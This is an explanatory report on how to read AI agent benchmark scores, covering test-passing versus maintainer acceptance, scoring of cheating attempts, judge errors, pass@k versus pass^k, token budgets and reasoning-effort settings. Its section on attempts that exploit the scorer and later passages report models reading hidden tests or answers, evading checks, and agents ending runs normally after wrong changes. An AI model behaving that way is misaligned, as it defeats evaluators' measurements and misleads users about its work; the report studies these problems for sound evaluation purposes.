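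The five models passed the tests in about 56% of cases (265 of 475). The acceptance rate was about 21% before the adjustment (34.9 points below the pass rate) and about 32% after it (24.2 points below). METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, but they also found patches that didn't fix the problem or that broke other code. Claude Opus 4 had an overall acceptance rate little better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were only about quality, where the older model had failed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

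Better tests would probably close part of the gap. Dong and colleagues report that for the median agent among the top 30 on the Verified leaderboard, a stricter set of tests rejects 17.7% of the patches that passed the original tests. The rate ranges from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, so weak tests inflate some agents' scores more than others. Readability and style are much harder to test automatically.

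METR cautions that the result doesn't prove that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally have. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers had no access to the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches.

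The study also covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and it predates current models. METR found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. Claude Opus 5 now scores 97% on Verified, and a reader can't halve that score to estimate the share of its patches a maintainer would accept.

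### Attempts that exploit the scorer

Evaluators also call cheating on a task "reward hacking". METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this in several ways. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

An evaluator can count attempts that involve cheating as successes, count them as failures, or leave them out. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, of which four succeed without cheating, three fail without cheating, and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator leaves those attempts out.

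For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice changed the time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The longer two are far above the suite's 16-hour limit, and METR considers none of the three robust. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

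Excluding cheating attempts can favor the agent. If it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, excluding those attempts removes likely failures and keeps its successes. Exclusion can also leave too little data. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating attempts as failures can instead understate the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly.

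Counting cheating as success is the most generous rule, and it is hard to defend as a measure of skill at the intended task. Evaluators who don't look for cheating apply this rule by default. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them before it changes any scores. An evaluator with the same rule as METR but a less thorough search would report higher scores. METR also believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so it can vary between evaluators.

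PaperBench lets agents browse the web but forbids them to use the original authors' code or other people's replications. OpenAI searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses and had people check the matches. It found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored each one zero. With so few cases, the rule hardly affected the published averages.

Some cheating is difficult to detect automatically. In RE-Bench's Restricted Architecture MLM environment, models sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, which the scoring software couldn't detect, though Kwa and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their results. Keeping the measurements behind pass/fail results can help. Dong and colleagues found two cases of cheating by GPT-5.3-Codex in their Terminal-Bench runs, both of which had passed the tests but stood out in the measurements.

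### Mistakes by language-model judges

Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper, so they used a language model as the judge. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the rubric and the ten files it ranked most relevant, and decides whether the attempt passes. Grading an attempt with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge costs about $66.

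PaperBench tested its AI judge by comparing the judge's decisions with those of human experts. It reports an F1 score, which falls both when the judge passes work that the experts failed and when it fails work that they passed. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The best judge using o3-mini scored 0.83, while GPT-4o scored 0.73 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59. Two PaperBench scores may therefore differ because the evaluators used different judges.

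Individual mistakes don't fully cancel out over a long rubric. A judge based on o1 agreed with the experts on 84% of requirements, so it was wrong on 16%. Suppose it is equally likely to be wrong about met and unmet requirements, and an agent really meets 20% of them. The judge passes 84% of the requirements the agent met and 16% of those it didn't, for a score of about 30% (0.84 × 20% + 0.16 × 80%). An agent that really meets 80% would get about 70%. The errors raise low scores and lower high ones, so the true 60-point gap between the agents shrinks to about 41.

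Real judges may err more often in one direction, which would shift scores that way. Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve over time, which would make new scores more accurate but not comparable with old ones unless someone regraded the old attempts. Agents could also learn to exploit a judge. Dong and colleagues cite research in which a single token fooled one, and they recommend using language models to help write the tests but not to score attempts.

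### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

Ordinary scoring programs make mistakes as well. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed checks in seven. They also cite an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, which found that about one in six of the runs marked as failures had succeeded.

Epoch AI has started to collect this kind of information in its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* on October 8, 2026. Epoch AI labels a benchmark Verified or Flawed, or states that it doesn't have enough information to decide. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI had rated one more benchmark Verified and three Flawed, and did not have enough published information to decide on another four.

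The names are easy to confuse, and Epoch AI rates SWE-bench Verified as Flawed. Epoch AI has also found serious problems in its own benchmarks. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes the revision of its mathematics benchmark, and Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

A Flawed label is a good reason to ignore small differences between scores, but readers can't tell from it whether a particular score is too high or too low, as with the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If the publisher has since repaired the benchmark, readers also need to check that both scores come from the original version or both from the repaired one.

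## How many attempts a score allows

An agent that fails a task may solve it on the next try, so a score depends on how many attempts the agent gets and which of them count. On OpenAI's benchmark of Kaggle competitions, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an agent built on GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions with one attempt at each. With six attempts at each, it won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions. *MLE-bench* notes that this is about the same as the stronger o1-preview's score with one attempt, 16.9%.

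### What the labels mean

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. An evaluator can estimate it from one attempt per task, or average many attempts per task for a less noisy estimate. Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is therefore still a pass@1 score, even though it averages 15 attempts per task.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

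In best-of-k, the agent makes k attempts and submits one. The result depends heavily on how the agent or evaluator picks that attempt. Pass@k is equivalent to picking with the answer key, since the evaluator runs the hidden tests on every attempt and counts the task as solved if any attempt passes. Someone fixing a real bug has no hidden tests, so they need a selector, which picks an attempt using evidence available at the time, such as the code itself or a second model's opinion of it.

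In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. They had an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each task. Their selector uses a language model to reject bad patches, then compares the remaining ones in pairs and submits the patch that wins the most comparisons.

| What the agent submits | Tasks solved |
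|---|---|
| Its only attempt | 67.0% |
| The selector's choice from eight attempts | 76.4% |
| A passing patch, if any of the eight passes the hidden tests | 79.0% |

The selector captured 9.4 of the 12 points that the extra attempts made available. It did much worse with patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B. At least one of that model's patches was correct on 79.2% of tasks, but the selector's choices solved only 67.0%, or 69.6% when it could also read the project's code. The two models look equal when patches are chosen using the hidden tests, but a user relying on the selector would get clearly better results from GPT-5.4 nano. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that a poor selector sometimes did worse than no selection.

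More attempts don't make up for a weak method of choosing the final answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), majority voting and two other selection methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts, while the score from checking every attempt against the answer key kept rising to nearly 100%. A correct answer that appears in only a few attempts can't win a majority vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that reliable checkers exist in only a few areas, such as code with a test suite or mathematics with a proof checker, and that a wrong answer can still pass a limited set of tests.

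### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator could estimate pass@4 by making four attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded. It is more accurate to make more attempts and work out what share of all possible groups of four contain a success. For a task with n attempts and c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten attempts. The ten attempts form C(10, 4) = 210 groups of four, and C(8, 4) = 70 of them contain only failures. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 70/210, or 67%, for a task that the agent solves 20% of the time. The evaluator repeats this for every task and averages the results.

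*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the formula above, shows that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives results that are consistently too low. In this example, it gives 59%. The calculation works as if the evaluator drew attempts from the pool and put each one back, so the same failure can appear several times in one group.

The formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The shortcut, (c/n)^k, errs in the other direction and overestimates the score. An agent with eight successes in ten attempts has a pass^4 of 33% by the formula and 41% by the shortcut. Some evaluators still prefer the shortcut because the formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes.

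*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortcut for ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks (25.2%), but its published pass^20 is 30.6%. Claude Opus 5's published figure of 47.5% matches the share of tasks it always passed, so the published results may mix the two methods.

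Both formulas also require that earlier attempts do not affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. ThinkingBox-Bench therefore resets its databases before each attempt.

### Why pass@1 doesn't determine the rest

Three imaginary agents can all score 50% with one attempt and differ widely with four.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves half of the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
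| B: solves every task half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| C: has success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Extra attempts don't help Agent A, because it fails the same tasks every time. Agent B has only a 6% chance (0.5^4) of failing all four attempts at a task, and the same chance of succeeding in all four.

GPT-5 falls between A and B on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the "sometimes" tasks, its pass@1 would be 50%, its pass@4 about 65% and its pass^4 about 35%. The "always" label slightly overstates reliability, since an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six attempts that METR allows.

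The ThinkingBox-Bench results show how much real models can differ. The last column below is based on the number of tasks each model passed in all 20 attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 attempts | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

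GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a point of each other on pass@1. Kimi-K3 solved far more tasks at least once, but the number it solved on every attempt was less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's. Either model could appear well ahead, depending on which column a report used.

### Multi-attempt scores in published reports

**MLE-bench and CORE-Bench.** On MLE-bench, o1-preview's score doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. With a 16.9% chance in every competition, it would have reached 77% with eight attempts, so its successes must have come mostly from the same competitions. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An agent built on GPT-4o solved 22.2% of the hard tasks with one attempt and 8.9% in all three of its attempts. If its odds had been equal on every task, it would have solved only about 1% all three times. These models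 are long out of date, but the results show that it was already unsafe to assume equal odds.

A single attempt can also contain retries. In the original MLE-bench, an agent could check only whether its submission had a valid format. MLE-Bench Revised allows three scored submissions per attempt, so even a one-attempt score includes some help from the answer key.

**RE-Bench.** Evaluators have used best-of-k on RE-Bench with a fixed total time. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts per environment, a total of 32 hours that could also be split into four eight-hour attempts. Keeping the best result is more realistic on RE-Bench than on SWE-bench because an agent can often measure its own success, for example by timing a GPU program. But in the Scaling Law Experiment, it can't check its prediction without doing the large training run.

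Keeping the best result strongly favors inconsistent agents. In the earlier example of pass marks, the steady and erratic agents had the same average, but the steady agent's best score was 0.62 and the erratic agent's was 1.1.

**High-compute scores.** Developers sometimes publish a second, higher score from several parallel attempts. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by the coding-tool company Verdent, lists Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2%, and 82.0% "w/ parallel compute". Verdent's own agent, using the same model, scored 76.1% with one attempt and 81.2% with three.

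The 82.0% and the 81.2% may not measure the same thing, even though they are close. Verdent counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts passes the hidden tests. A reader can't tell from the words "parallel compute" how many attempts Anthropic made or how it chose among them. A customer could expect similar results if Anthropic used a selector that the customer also has, but not if it used the hidden tests.

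SRE-Bench requires an agent to figure out how 262 compiled programs work without seeing their source code. OpenAI reported both one-attempt and four-attempt results for GPT-6 Astra on it.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Sol by 32 points when each model gets one attempt and by about 31 when each gets four, so the number of attempts hardly affects the comparison as long as it is the same for both. But the system card's text gives only the four-attempt scores, while the results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the one-attempt scores. Taking Astra's score from the card and Sol's from the table would give Astra a 43-point lead.

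**ExploitBench.** GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench comes from pooling five attempts. The benchmark has 16 checks for each browser flaw, covering stages from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. OpenAI gives credit for every check the model passes in any of the five attempts, and full credit if the model runs arbitrary code in any of them. Pooling can therefore give a higher score than keeping the best attempt. If one attempt passes checks 1 to 8 and another passes checks 5 to 12, the pooled score is 12 out of 16, although neither attempt passed more than eight.

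The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking challenges from CyScenarioBench. The model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. OpenAI's summary doesn't include the number of attempts, so "nine out of ten" is a pass@k score with an unknown k.

### Which score suits which question

Pass@k suits questions about what a persistent user could achieve, provided the user can recognize a success. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, so a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts may be nearly as dangerous as one that succeeds every time. OpenAI applies this logic to its multi-turn jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get harmful help from a model. The model passes only if every allotted attack fails.

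Pass^k is better for judging whether an agent can repeatedly do the same work without supervision. Retrying helps only if someone notices the failure. Li and colleagues analyzed about 80,000 failed attempts on ThinkingBox-Bench and found that in 81% of them, the agent had changed records and then ended the conversation normally. A manager who relied on the agent's final message would have had no reason to ask for another attempt, and the wrong booking or refund would already have gone through.

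Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who gives an agent a job once and uses whatever comes back. If the product includes a selector, the relevant score is best-of-k with that selector.

AI research probably needs more than one of these measures. A company that wants faster training code can run 50 versions and keep the fastest, so a high pass@k is valuable there. Picking the correct one of 50 explanations for a failed experiment is much harder, so pass@k would overstate how much the agent helps with that task.

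Extra attempts also cost money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and human review, by the number of successes. At $2 per attempt and a 25% success rate, each success costs $8 before counting human review. This calculation doesn't show whether one long attempt would be a better use of the same tokens.

### Converting between them

An exact conversion requires the number of successes on each task. If a report gives those numbers and the evaluator ran at least k attempts per task, a reader can apply the formulas above.

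If a report gives only pass@1, a reader can calculate limits on pass@k. Pass@k is at least pass@1, as with Agent A, and at most 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, as with Agent B. Fable 5.1's 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore implies a pass@4 between 55.8% and 96.2%. Likewise, GPT-5.4 nano's pass@8 of 79.0% alone implies only that its pass@1 is between about 18% and 79%.

To estimate a score for more attempts than an evaluator made, a reader has to assume something about how success rates vary across tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives pass@k for success rates that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes Agent C's even spread. The estimate depends on the fitted curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one existing fitting method gives too much weight to tasks with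 very low success rates. That would tend to make predictions for many attempts too low.

No formula converts pass@1 or pass@k into a best-of-k score with a selector. Someone has to run the selector, although it can use the original attempts if the evaluator saved them.

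## Token budgets and reasoning-effort settings

An agent that runs out of budget usually fails the task, even if it was one step from finishing. Evaluators limit each attempt by tokens, turns, hours or dollars. A turn is one request to the model plus the action that follows. Two reports can use the same tasks, success criterion and number of attempts but give different scores because one evaluator stopped the agent sooner.

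### Why the limits don't convert into one another

Later turns use more tokens than earlier ones because the model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold resends the whole history each time. If every turn adds 500 tokens to the history, an agent has processed about 0.6 million tokens after 50 turns and 15.7 million after 250, which is about 25 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

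In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump when they used their own runs to convert evaluators' turn limits on SWE-bench Pro to tokens. A 50-turn limit came to about 473,000 tokens, and a 250-turn limit to about 16 million. These are medians across six models, so any one model's figure could be quite different.

Whether a model finishes a task within a time limit depends partly on the speed of the servers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the time limits on Terminal-Bench by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for DeepSeek V4 Flash, to allow for the availability of their hosting service. With the standard limits, those models might have failed for reasons unrelated to their ability.

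The number of tokens a spending limit buys changes with prices. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. A $2 limit would have bought five times as many tokens after the cut as before it.

Even two limits stated in tokens may not be comparable, because some evaluators count only the tokens a model writes, while others also count those it reads. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so the second count can be many times larger.

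An exact conversion therefore requires logs of the actual attempts. Many reports don't even state the limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied and found no token limit in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no turn limit in 57. A reader of those sources can't tell whether the evaluator set no limit or set one and didn't report it.

### AISI's study of larger budgets

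McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested how much scores rise when agents get far more tokens than usual. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. They also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five attempts per task under each condition. When an agent's history outgrew the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary.

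An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it received a message saying whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. The cybersecurity tests always gave this feedback. If an agent kept submitting the same answer, a language-model judge ended the attempt.

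Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions, and HealthBench grades medical advice against criteria written by doctors. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain over the usual budget | Progress at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models still improving |
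| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Two oldest models leveled off early; most newer ones still improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Most models had leveled off |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | All six leveled off within the usual budget |
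| AISI's short hacking tasks | 71 | 2.5 to 50 million | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 10 to 100 million | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five models still improving |

A model counted as "still improving" if it gained about 0.3 points or more over the last doubling of its token budget. This threshold is low, so all six models can meet it on Terminal-Bench even though the extra tokens added only 1.3 points on average.

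The Terminal-Bench gain also depends on the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues measured it from a budget of 7.3 million tokens, which they treat as equivalent to 3.3 hours, the longest time limit on any task. The median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, starts at 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who follows the usual 15-minute limits may therefore miss much more than 1.3 points.

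The two largest gains warrant some caution. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so its 11.7-point gain amounts to less than one and a half tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Agents there used much of the budget to submit many short answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct, so submitting more answers could raise the score even without better reasoning. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro.

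Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting again raised success by 25.2 points when agents were told whether they were right and by 9.3 points when they weren't. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Pro (16.0 and 12.7 points), and feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. Two scores with the same token budget can therefore differ because only one evaluator told the agent when it was wrong.

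With the same scaffold, a larger token budget could have helped only the attempts that ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 65.8% of attempts succeeded, 13.2% ran out of tokens and 21.0% ended because the agent repeated itself. If every attempt that ran out had succeeded, the success rate would have been 79.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, only 0.3% of attempts ran out, so more tokens could have raised the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Readers can calculate this upper limit for any report that gives the success rate and the share of attempts that hit the budget.

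Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. In the task-by-task analysis, which excluded The Last Ones, they solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The same small budget can therefore understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's.

All these results come from one simple scaffold, and a better one might make use of tokens this one wasted. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026. McFadyen and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with published ones, because they used subsets of tasks and unusual rules.

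### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI also estimated how the token budget affects 80% time horizons on its short hacking tasks. For the most capable models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Small token budgets shorten measured time horizons because long tasks use the most tokens. AISI compared the human time for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in line with human time, though with a lot of variation. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. For example, no model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30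 million tokens.

The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It was steeper because the larger budget multiplied newer models' horizons by a larger factor. The trend measures how fast horizons double, so multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor would not have changed the slope.

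AISI earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using the 2.5-million-token budget. A 60% steeper trend would have a doubling time of about 2.9 months. This is only a rough illustration, since the two trends cover different periods.

The 14-hour figure can't be compared with METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is a 50% horizon on mostly software tasks. It's also unclear whether METR's horizons would grow as much with more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software work, and the small gain on SWE-bench Pro is consistent with that.

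### What an effort label means

Reasoning effort changes how an agent works as well as how much it reasons. Sun and colleagues found that at higher settings, agents checked their own work more and made more requests to the model. Even on SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high ("xhigh").

Developers build these settings in different ways. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to effort words in their instructions. Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a limit. Kimi K3's developer penalized training attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. These methods give no reason to expect that "high" means the same amount of reasoning in different models.

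Models also differ in the effort settings they offer. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol at none, low, medium, high and extra-high, but Kimi K3 has only low, high and max. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that requesting medium effort from Kimi K3 gives the same result as requesting high. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a numeric setting instead. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites results in which raising this setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

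The same effort label can also mean different things in two tests of one company's models. Kapoor and colleagues used a "high" setting that gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens for reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per request and ran Anthropic's models at extra-high but OpenAI's at high. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its labels represent, so outsiders can't check whether those two settings were equivalent.

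If a report doesn't state the effort setting, the evaluator may have used the default. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the default was medium for the GPT-5.6 models and high for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, extended reasoning is also off in Opus 4.8 unless the user requests it, while Sonnet 5 adjusts the amount automatically. A comparison of two models "at default settings" can therefore be between one at medium effort and another at high effort.

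Changing settings can also make scores hard to compare over time. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs faster, doesn't compare scores between its first two versions, partly because the effort levels used for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 changed from one version to the next.

### Whether more effort raises the score

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In their abstract, they describe this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect and there were no ties, about 18 combinations would show lower accuracy by chance. The result is good evidence that higher effort didn't reliably help these models, but only weak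 evidence that it hurt them.

Sun and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with one attempt per task.

| Effort | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | SWE-bench Pro, 44 tasks | Same 44 tasks, with the answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Low | 76.4% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Medium | 76.4% | 72.7% | 56.8% |
| High | 85.4% | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Extra-high | 82.0% | 77.3% | 59.1% |

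On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved three fewer tasks at extra-high reasoning effort than at high. It failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. With one attempt per task, luck could easily explain a difference that small.

The bigger problem is in the SWE-bench Pro columns, where much of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding the answers. In the original version, GPT-5.6 Sol read the correct fix in the project's change history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Extra-high scored 16 points higher than low, but after Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, both scored 59.1%. With only 44 tasks, this doesn't rule out a real benefit from effort.

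On other tasks, reasoning effort makes a large difference to scores. Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models on 210 data-analysis tasks for a simulated food delivery company, such as forecasting costs and finding fraudulent accounts. Each score is an average out of 100, with one run per task at each setting.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
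| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | Same as high |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tie at extra-high reasoning effort, but Astra leads by almost 20 points at medium. Readers who saw only the extra-high scores would get a very different idea of how the models compare from readers who saw only the medium scores.

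The benefit of higher effort can be hard to detect, even for a model that gains a lot from it elsewhere. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) includes three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at each of four effort settings on a particle physics analysis. No run at low effort scored above 11% of the expert result. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three runs at medium, the default, ranged from 8% to 89%. A run at max cost $69, about twice the $34 at medium, with no sign of a better result.

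Higher effort can also lower a score by using up the token budget before the agent finishes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has 2 million tokens. At 15,000 tokens a step, it finishes with 500,000 left, but at 30,000 it runs out two-thirds of the way through. Spending limits can have the same effect. The rules that Sun and colleagues followed for SWE-bench Pro count a correct patch as a failure if the attempt cost more than $5.

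An agent can also run out of context space for its history. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train small language models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 at medium effort and 17.2 at high effort, which used almost twice as many tokens. The paper attributes the lower score to the agent having to compress its history more often. However, the medium result varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The later GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high than at medium, so the best setting may differ between versions of a model.

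### Modes that use several agents

Some products run several agents in parallel on one task. An effort label then describes only how much each agent reasons, and the total amount of reasoning also depends on the number of agents. Ten agents that each work for an hour use ten agent-hours, but a report with a one-hour time limit could describe this as a one-hour attempt. It is also less clear what counts as one attempt, because the agents may each try the whole task and submit only the best result.

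McFadyen and colleagues didn't test these modes, but calculated what happens when ten independent attempts share the token budget of one long attempt. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten attempts sharing the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
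| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Matching total tokens is thus not enough to make two scores comparable. The right-hand column shows pass@10 scores, so a real product would probably gain less, though agents that share their findings might do better than ten that work alone. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, splitting helped only near the largest budgets, because each agent needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

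To compare a multi-agent score with a single-agent one, a reader needs to know the number of agents, the total tokens they used and how the final answer was chosen.

### Curves, matched budgets and their cost

McFadyen and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with a curve that shows performance at each budget. To compare generations of models, they suggest using the same rules and the same wide range of budgets. OpenAI plots performance against reasoning effort, which is a step in this direction, although effort labels would be harder to compare across companies than token counts.

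Evaluators can use one set of long runs to calculate the success rate at every token budget up to the runs' limit. If an agent first solves a task after 6 million tokens, the evaluator counts a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. Two parties with different limits can then compare their results at the smaller limit, as long as the one with the larger limit recorded how many tokens the agent had used at each success. This works less well if agents know their budget and pace themselves, because an agent with 2 million tokens might then behave differently from one with 50 million.

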